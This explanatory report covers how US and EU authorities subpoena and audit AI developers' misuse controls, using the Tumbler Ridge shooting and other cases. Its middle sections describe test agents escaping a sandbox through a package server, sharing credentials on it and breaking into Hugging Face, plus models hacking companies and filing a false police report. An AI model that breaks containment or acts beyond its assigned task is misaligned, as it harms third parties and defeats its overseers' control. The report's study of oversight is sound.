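# Government subpoenas and first-party audits of AI companies' misuse controls

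## Background: why governments are asking to see AI companies' internal controls

In the second half of 2026, authorities in the United States and Europe began using their investigative powers to find out how AI developers (firms that train and offer large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) keep their models from doing harm. They have mostly demanded records about internal controls, which are the rules, technical safeguards and approval steps a company uses to prevent, detect or correct a harm. The US powers are older than modern AI, and officials have long used them on lenders, drug makers and other ordinary businesses. The European Union has newer powers under its AI Act, which its authorities started enforcing on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

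By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI faced the heaviest government demands. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive and unfair business practices, has sent each company demands of more than 50 pages and ordered Anthropic executives to testify, as Infobae reported in *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). An FTC investigation is not an accusation, and as of early November the agency had announced no action against either company. Alabama and California have each subpoenaed OpenAI, and eight states sued it on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, as Infobae also reported. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has sent written questions to both companies and plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic,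 OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

On 29 September the heads of several large AI firms met President Trump and signed a statement of principles voluntarily committing them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A day later California served its subpoena and the FTC made its investigation public. The subject here is orders to produce records of such controls, which are very different from a promise to have them.

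### Misuse and agent incidents

Misuse means a person, whether a customer or a member of the developer's staff, using a model to do harm or break the developer's rules. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation over a suspected case of misuse in April 2026. Investigators allege that the suspect in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University planned the attack with help from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot (Lyn 2026, Anadolu Agency). The attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI for information on how it handles users' threats to harm themselves or others, according to GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*. California had opened a separate investigation in January, after people used Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of women and children.

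An agent is a model that software allows to carry out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or browsing the web. In an agent incident, a model acting on its own does something harmful that nobody asked for. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) used the phrase "dangerous actions that no human directed" to describe the event that did more than any other to bring on the government demands of 2026.

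In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers (automatic filters) that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, from 8 July agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet through it. They also used the server as a message board, on which METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200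 agents. One agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for solutions to the test combined credentials like these with newly found flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), with a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, over activity inside OpenAI's systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 21 July the company disclosed its part. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggested a connection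 to the tests, according to the Hugging Face account quoted in security technologist Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

An agent incident and misuse can look alike to the victim. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but not which model had powered the attack, and it acknowledged that someone might have "jailbroken" a commercial model (tricked it into ignoring its restrictions). The two companies established the link by comparing credentials and logs. This gives officials a practical reason to want the developer's internal records, since without them it may be impossible to tell which kind of event took place.

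Even with the records, people disagree about what to call the intrusion. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions and did not show them acting on their own, as Infobae reported. He is partly right, since OpenAI's staff had told the agents to break into software. But they had not told them to break into Hugging Face, and one agent's logged reasoning contains the words "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF". That seems enough to call the intrusion an agent incident, while leaving OpenAI answerable for the task and the setting it chose.

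The label affects whom an investigator can pursue, since a misuse case has a user to prosecute. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from its author's experiment in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris wrote the worm, while OpenAI's staff did not write the attack. The civil investigators have taken an easier approach by asking what precautions the company had in place, which they can establish without showing that anyone intended harm.

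### From agent incidents to misuse controls

Agent incidents, the largest of which involved Hugging Face, triggered most of the government demands of 2026. Anthropic said on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI admitted that its agents had acted unexpectedly on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

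The demands nevertheless cover the safeguards, monitoring and sign-off procedures that guard against misuse. The clearest example is the classifiers involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI turns them off to test a model's full ability, but leaves them on for public use so that customers cannot use the model in an attack. An investigator who asks why they were off in July will want to know who may turn them off, who approved it that time and what monitoring ran in their place. The answers describe a misuse control as much as a containment control. They also bear on misuse by insiders, because an employee who can remove a safeguard for a test could remove it for another purpose.

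Officials' demands have touched on both misuse and agent incidents. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his subpoena, he said developers must ensure their models "do not perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His wording covers agent incidents, in which a model carries out an attack itself, and misuse, in which it helps someone else do so. The FTC has asked for documents on safeguards and privacy policies as well as safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The European Commission's October questions to Anthropic and OpenAI covered how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

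Government requests don't cover all misuse controls equally, though. Nearly all of Alabama's were about model testing and break-ins by AI agents, so OpenAI could answer every request in full and still reveal rather little about how it stops a customer from planning a shooting.

### The demands so far

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony that a court can enforce. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026) is a typical example. It begins with very broad definitions, followed by instructions and then sixteen requests. The instructions require OpenAI to hand over earlier drafts along with final versions, and to name whoever destroyed any relevant document that no longer exists. OpenAI must also list any document it withholds as privileged (privilege is a legal right to withhold certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers)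 and give its grounds. Whoever compiles the response must supply an affidavit with it.

Several other instruments work much like a subpoena. A civil investigative demand (CID) is a subpoena-like order that the FTC and many state attorneys general use before any lawsuit, and journalists often call it a subpoena. The FTC can also issue a 6(b) order, which requires a company to answer questions for a study, even if no violation is suspected. A request for information (RFI) is the European Commission's formal demand for documents and answers under the AI Act. A preservation letter is weaker than any of these. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent one to OpenAI in August, telling the company to keep its records and warning of court sanctions if it didn't.

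Officials were questioning AI companies well before any AI agent had broken into a computer system. The FTC's first inquiry into OpenAI, in 2023, covered the company's procedures against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. The 6(b) orders that the FTC sent to five companies in January 2024 concerned investments and partnerships and had little to do with safeguards. A second set, in 2025, concerned chatbots used by children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The pace of inquiries increased after the summer of 2026. The European Commission made its first regulatory move under the AI Act by questioning more than 30 companies at once, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from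 EU on safety, transparency measures*. Alabama issued a subpoena the same month, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

| Date | Demand | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FTC sends a CID to OpenAI | Frankfurt Kurnit |
| January 2024 | FTC sends 6(b) orders to five companies | FTC |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC sends 6(b) orders to seven companies | Axios |
| April 2026 | Florida subpoenas OpenAI | GigaLaw |
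| 12 June 2026 | Coalition of state attorneys general subpoenas OpenAI | Lyn |
| 3 August 2026 | Fifteen state attorneys general send OpenAI a preservation letter | Iowa Attorney General |
| 20 August 2026 | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | The Next Web |
| August 2026 | Commission sends RFIs to more than 30 companies | Borak |
| 30 September 2026 | California subpoenas OpenAI | California Department of Justice |
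| 14 October 2026 | FTC sends CIDs to Anthropic and OpenAI | CBS News |
| October 2026 | Commission sends RFIs on agent incidents to Anthropic and OpenAI | Punto Informatico |
| 26 October 2026 | FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | Infobae |
| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports the Commission's plan for formal proceedings | Bloomberg |

### Audits, and whether a control works

A subpoena obtains only what a company has already written down, and much of what a company writes about its own controls comes from audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits of algorithms by the auditor's relation to the company. The company's own staff carry out a first-party audit, a contractor it hires carries out a second-party audit, and an outsider with no contract with the company carries out a third-party audit. (In quality management, a second-party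 audit is a customer's inspection of its supplier.) When a contractor works under the company's direction, it makes sense to treat the audit as first-party for most purposes, because the company sets the scope and sees the result first.

The inquiries that followed the Hugging Face intrusion show that these categories can overlap. OpenAI's own staff reconstructed the events. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers, so its work was done on the company's behalf and may be privileged. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own report and come closest to being third parties, but they worked from data that OpenAI chose to share.

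Whoever audits a control has to establish both its design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people ran it as described, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked in practice over a period. These terms come from financial auditing. OpenAI's sandbox and its monitoring failed in these two different ways.

The sandbox's design was weak. Many of the isolated agents shared one set of credentials for Artifactory, which could reach the internet, so an agent that got control of the server's requests had a way out even when everyone at OpenAI followed the procedure. The monitoring tool worked as intended. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the intrusion began, it alerted staff to agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff then advised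 that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals could, with hindsight, have prompted an earlier response. It also maintained that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the safeguards' design, because they were not running at the time.

Suppose that in early June an official had demanded OpenAI's containment procedures for cybersecurity tests. The reply would have described isolated sandboxes and a monitoring tool that alerts responders, and it could have been entirely accurate. In early July, the record of the 27 June alert would have revealed far more, but only to someone who knew to ask for it and understood why letting the run continue was a mistake. How much can an official learn about a control by demanding documents about it?

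## The controls against misuse and the records they leave

The evidence available to a subpoena or an audit depends on the records each control leaves. A classifier can log a score for every message it processes, while a decision not to call the police may leave only a few messages between colleagues. Developers apply their controls to a harmful request in a fairly fixed order, starting with the usage policy and ending, in rare cases, with a referral to the police. OpenAI's controls against violent users are among the best documented, because the company had to explain them publicly after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

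### From the usage policy to the flagged account

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI's prohibits threats, weapons development, terrorism and attempts to get around its safeguards, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A policy needs staff to enforce it. They apply it in every later decision about misuse, so an investigator needs the exact wording in force on the day in question. The current text is public, but the company's policy staff usually hold the older versions and the longer guidance on how reviewers should treat hard cases.

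Customer checks for an ordinary chatbot account are limited. OpenAI had the Tumbler Ridge shooter's name, email address, IP addresses (which identify an internet connection) and rough location, according to the complaint described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI also estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18. An adult it wrongly treats as a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an outside firm, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). Persona may therefore hold some identity records that a demand addressed only to OpenAI could miss.

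Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. After release, refusals appear only in the chat transcripts unless the company tags them. Before release, developers record refusals in test results, some of which they publish in a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, for instance, gives the share of test prompts in each forbidden category on which the model avoided a prohibited answer. OpenAI chose those prompts, so an investigator would want to see them along with the scores.

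Developers also publish threat reports on the misuse they have found. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, and from those requests OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. It banned the accounts involved, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). OpenAI seems to have learned more from the editing requests than from the one ChatGPT refused. Threat reports cover only the cases that a company detected and chose to publish, so readers can't use them to work out how often a control failed.

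Automated classifiers check what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes a fast classifier that picks out any conversation about biology, and a slower reasoning model that then decides whether an answer falls into a forbidden category and whether to block it. A classifier typically gives each item a score, and the company sets the threshold that triggers a response. A low threshold catches more harmful messages but also raises more false alarms. The records are the scores, the alerts, the threshold and the history of changes to it. Investigators could easily overlook the history, which shows who changed the threshold, when and with what justification.

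The threshold also determines what human reviewers see. In OpenAI's work against child sexual abuse, experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it, so no reviewer sees an item that scores just below the threshold. In November 2026 the company released an image classifier whose risk scores help reviewers decide what to look at first. In internal tests it cut the number of images needing review by 48 percent while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Anyone judging whether a company has enough reviewers would therefore need to know which classifier was selecting their material at the time.

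In some systems, editing a written policy changes what gets through, even if the software stays the same. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of written policies that other companies can give as prompts to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that sorts content according to whatever policy it receives. The edit history of such a policy matters as much as a log of code changes.

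Account monitoring looks for patterns that appear only across a long conversation or several, and for banned users who come back. It produces an account history that links flags, warnings and related accounts. Safety and security teams normally hold these records together with the classifier logs, but companies keep different records for different lengths of time. Anthropic's privacy terms in 2025 allowed it to keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so an official who asked in the fourth year could get the scores without the chat. Under OpenAI's terms at the time, it was to erase a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for security and legal duties.

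### Review, suspension and the police

When OpenAI's systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. Each step should leave a case note giving the reviewer's name, the time, the material they read and their reasons. These notes are probably the most revealing records in the sequence, since they show how a person applied the policy to a real case. They also contain users' private conversations, which makes a company reluctant to hand them over.

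A suspension leaves an entry in an enforcement log and, if the user appeals, a file on the appeal. Restoring an account can matter as much as suspending one. A woman who sued OpenAI in 2026 alleges that its systems flagged her stalker's account over "mass casualty weapons" and that OpenAI suspended the account, then restored it after a human review. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that police arrested the man in January 2026 on charges that included bomb threats. If the allegation is true, the reviewer's note on why the account was restored may be the most important document in the case.

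OpenAI has added milder steps. It said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account after several such endings. For suspected child abuse requests, ChatGPT will remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours. An investigator would want to know whether OpenAI keeps its own copy of a conversation removed from the user's screen.

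The last decision is whether to tell the police. Federal law requires a US company to report any child sexual abuse material it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and, since 2024, to preserve the reported material for a year. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. There is no comparable general duty to report threats of violence, so the company writes its own test and applies it case by case.

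Around the summer of 2025, OpenAI typically used that discretion to refer some 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the two figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen at least 25-fold. Looser criteria, better detection and a growing number of users could each have contributed, but nobody can tell how much each did without the internal criteria and the case files.

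Companies also publish counts of government requests for user data, which don't include the cases companies refer to officials themselves. OpenAI received 224 requests for account details without chat content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 146 cases, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 620 in the first half of 2026.

The records a company refers to the police can omit evidence needed to investigate the company itself. In 2026 OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT a plan to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today report. Federal agents passed two months of his chats to the county sheriff in May, and the police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges under a deal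 that gave him eight years' probation and no felony conviction. An officer who read the chats noted that they contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, so the file helped the police arrest him but would not show whether the model had discouraged him or played along.

### Controls on the company's own staff

The controls described so far assume that the company wants to stop the user. That assumption can fail when the user is a senior employee, who may be able to grant an exemption, move a threshold or delete a log. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but advanced AI could do their work. Davidson and colleagues worry that a small group might build a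 hidden loyalty into a model or keep its strongest abilities to themselves. Usage policies and customer bans don't protect against either, because the threat comes from the people who run those controls.

Even someone who doubts the coup scenario, which depends on AI able to replace much of a state's workforce, can see the need for separate controls on insiders. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) without authorisation, bypassing the company's code review. xAI could date the change to about 3:15 in the morning, presumably because it had a log, while users could see only the strange answers.

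The most sensitive permission is to use a model without its safeguards, as in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A well-run company would have a list of who holds this permission, who granted it, why, and when it expires, along with logs of what the holders asked the model to do. Security staff or the engineers who run research computing would normally keep both. The logs are much more reliable if the people they cover cannot edit them, so an investigator should ask who can edit them before relying on them.

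A developer's safety framework is a published document that sets out its rules for approving a release, including which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. Under the version of OpenAI's framework published in April 2025, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. This process should leave a paper trail of reports, a recommendation, a decision and board minutes. Investigators and auditors would look for cases in which the decision differed from the recommendation.

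The board's information depends largely on what executives choose to pass on. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tries to address this by letting staff report breaches anonymously to a designated officer, who must regularly update the board on substantial cases. Comparing the original complaints with the board's papers would show how much did not reach the board.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

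On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI's automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one of the victims' lawsuits alleges the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The alert would show the wording and the date, and the transcripts would show what triggered it.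 Van Rootselaar later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities had published her name. O'Leary wrote that the company already had a system for spotting returning offenders. That system's logs would show whether it failed to flag the second account or flagged it and nobody acted.

Accounts differ more sharply on what staff decided. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The plaintiffs allege that investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The threshold for alerting police at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious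 physical harm to others, according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

These accounts may not contradict each other. A reviewer could have found the threat credible but been unable to call it imminent. In that case the reviewers did their job, and the fault, if any, lay in a test that required both. Or the reviewers may have thought the account met the test and managers overruled them. The investigators' written assessment and any note of the final decision should show which happened.

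The two sides also dispute who made the decision. The complaints filed in September allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made it, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and told Bond that the investigators and the legal department both report to Kwon. In the remarks Bond quoted, Kwon did not say who made the decision. An approval entry or the emails from that week would be better evidence than either side's statement.

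OpenAI has changed its criteria since then. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that they were now flexible enough to cover a user who does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today. Global News asked when the change took effect and got no answer. Dated copies of each version of the protocol would show the date. The public wording is little help because most of the change was in the internal criteria. In April, OpenAI still described its test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", nearly the same wording as the test under which it made no referral in 2025.

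Canadian officials have tried to examine those criteria in several ways. Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it. By late April, Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing the company's protocols, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argued for making companies publish their escalation standards and yearly referral numbers. That seems a sensible minimum, though checking whether staff followed a published standard would still require case files. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according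 to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", and it wants damages that include the cost of a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It also wants changes to ChatGPT and the shooter's chat logs, which OpenAI had refused to show provincial officials. The province alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" in the Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, and added a red line against violence only in December 2025. Dated versions of the Model Spec can show what the guidelines were in June 2025. The chat logs are needed to check whether ChatGPT followed them, because OpenAI acknowledges that its released models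 do not fully do so.

OpenAI and British Columbia disagree about where the important evidence is. In September, OpenAI asked the court to send the victims' cases to Canada because the police, the mental health providers and much of the evidence about causation are there (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The province replied in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). Each side has a point, because they are arguing about different questions. OpenAI's files can show what the company knew and why it kept quiet, but they can't show whether one telephone call could have prevented the shooting, as the province claims, because that depends on what the RCMP would have done with the call.

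On 3 December the judge ordered the chat logs released to the public with narrow redactions, mainly of advice on weapons and explosives, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Readers will be able to see how ChatGPT answered the shooter. The order covered only the chats, not the reviewers' notes or the record of the decision not to call the police.

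The same kinds of record exist, or ought to, at any large developer:

| Control | Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Dated versions and reviewers' guidance | What the company forbade on a given day |
| Customer checks | Sign-up data, IP addresses, age checks | Who the user was and what the company knew about them |
| Refusal training | Test results, chat transcripts | Whether the model turned down the request |
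| Classifiers | Scores, alerts, threshold history | Whether the system noticed, and who set its sensitivity |
| Account monitoring | Linked accounts and earlier flags | Whether a banned user came back |
| Human review | Case notes | What reviewers read and recommended |
| Suspension | Enforcement log, appeal file | How fast the company acted, and why it restored an account |
| Police referral | Criteria in force, decision memo | Who decided, and by what test |
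| Staff access | Permission list, usage logs | Who ran a model without safeguards, and with whose approval |
| Release approval | Safety reports, recommendation, board minutes | Whether leaders overrode their own advisers |

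## How US authorities compel documents and testimony

Developers publish few of these records, and no federal agency has a general power to inspect the rest. US officials rely mainly on consumer protection law, although prosecutors, charity regulators and securities regulators have their own powers. Under most of these powers, an official signs a demand, the company negotiates over how much to hand over, and if the talks fail, the official asks a court to order compliance. The FTC's procedure is the best documented, and its October 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI show much of it in use.

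### Why consumer law reaches safety controls

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC (2025) treats a practice as deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

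A false claim about safety can meet the test for deception. Suppose a developer tells customers that trained staff read every conversation its systems flag for planned violence, but the case notes show that they read one in ten. The claim is misleading whether or not anyone was harmed. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the October demands asked for marketing materials along with safety records. They asked for both because comparing them shows whether a company did what it promised.

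Weak safeguards can be an unfair practice even if the company promised nothing. The closest precedents concern data security. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that careless security could be an unfair practice, even though the hackers did the direct damage. A failed misuse control is similar, since an outsider does the harm and the company's fault is failing to stop it. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have reasonable security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. The FTC might therefore persuade a court that a developer's safeguards were too weak and still struggle to write an order that specifies how strong they must be.

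FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks existing law is enough for now. At an event in Austin on 25 September, he suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He also compared an agent to a tool, which leaves whoever gave the instruction responsible for the result. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson would consider new legislation only after consumer protection and product liability law had proved insufficient. Zweifel-Keegan added that the FTC could enforce the commitments that developers signed at the White House in September. This follows from the deception test, because a company that breaks a public promise may have misled people who relied on it.

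Ferguson has, however, opposed punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people might use it to deceive. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that such punishment stretched the agency's authority, and the FTC withdrew the order the following year, when he was chairman. In August 2026 he said the agency had stopped pursuing tools for a "potentially illegal" use and now policed false claims, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The FTC's draft policy on AI, published in July, also focuses on what companies promise, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*.

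By that reasoning, the FTC can pursue an agent incident more easily than misuse, since no customer chose to do the harm. Its case over misuse controls would rest mainly on what the developer had said about them, so a developer that had said very little would face less risk. Agent incidents are harder to pursue in another way, because their known victims are mostly companies and public bodies, and the unfairness test concerns injury to consumers.

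Other laws do not obviously fill these gaps. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are badly suited to AI agents because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only when a person intentionally gains access. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately, but the FTC Act imposes no general duty to do so. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt development of a model. Consumer law provides for none of these measures before a false claim or a likely injury. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*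 that Ferguson suspects leading firms want new rules as a "moat" against smaller competitors.

He may be right about the motive for some of these proposals, but that doesn't make consumer law a good way to set safety standards. Consumer law is better suited to checking whether a company kept its promises. This limitation matters much less during an investigation, when the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law.

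### An FTC demand from approval to contempt

**Approval.** Senior officials in the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection can open an investigation themselves, but they cannot compel anyone to answer until the commissioners pass a resolution authorising compulsory process. One commissioner must then sign each civil investigative demand (CID) and may not delegate the signature, under section 57b-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Resolutions can be very broad. In November 2023 the commissioners passed one that covers AI products and services for ten years, and the October 2026 demands may rest on it. When the FTC suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it may use only CIDs to compel evidence, under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024).

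A CID must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken. It must describe the documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and it must allow a reasonable time to collect them. The company may still learn little about what the FTC suspects, because a copy of the resolution counts as sufficient notice of the investigation's purpose. An investigator can hand the demand to an executive, leave it at the company's main office or send it by registered or certified mail.

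Most companies learn they are under investigation when they receive a CID or an informal request for information, according to Antitrust magazine (2017). FTC investigations are normally confidential, but the agency can confirm one if the target has disclosed it publicly or the commissioners decide disclosure is in the public interest. Anthropic and OpenAI had two weeks' warning because the FTC confirmed its inquiry before sending the demands. The agency had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. If so, the intrusion probably widened the inquiry but did not start it.

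In practice, an FTC demand of more than 50 pages starts a negotiation. The company must discuss it with FTC staff within 14 days, or it cannot formally challenge the demand. The agency's rule revisions in the Federal Register (2012) also made extra time depend on continued progress towards compliance. The two sides usually discuss whose files the company will search, which dates and search terms it will use, and what it will produce first.

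These details can decide what investigators find at an AI developer. A year of classifier scores might run to billions of entries, so staff may have to accept a sample. If the company draws the sample only from suspended accounts, it will contain no case in which a reviewer wrongly dismissed an alert. According to Antitrust magazine, staff tend to believe executives more readily than outside lawyers, and documents from the ordinary course of business more readily than oral assurances. A reviewer's note from the week of an incident should therefore carry more weight than the company's later explanation.

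**Petition to quash.** A company that cannot reach agreement may petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. The petition is due within 20 days of service, or by the date for producing the documents if that is sooner, although an investigator can extend the deadline in writing. It must contain every objection and may not exceed 5,000 words, according to LegalFix's *Petitions to limit or quash Commission compulsory process*. The Commission both authorises the demand and rules on the petition. Meanwhile, the company must comply with any part it has not challenged.

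The 20 days for the demands of 14 October ended on 3 November, unless staff extended them or set an earlier date for the documents. The FTC normally publishes both the petition and its ruling, so a company that wants to keep the details private has a good reason to keep negotiating.

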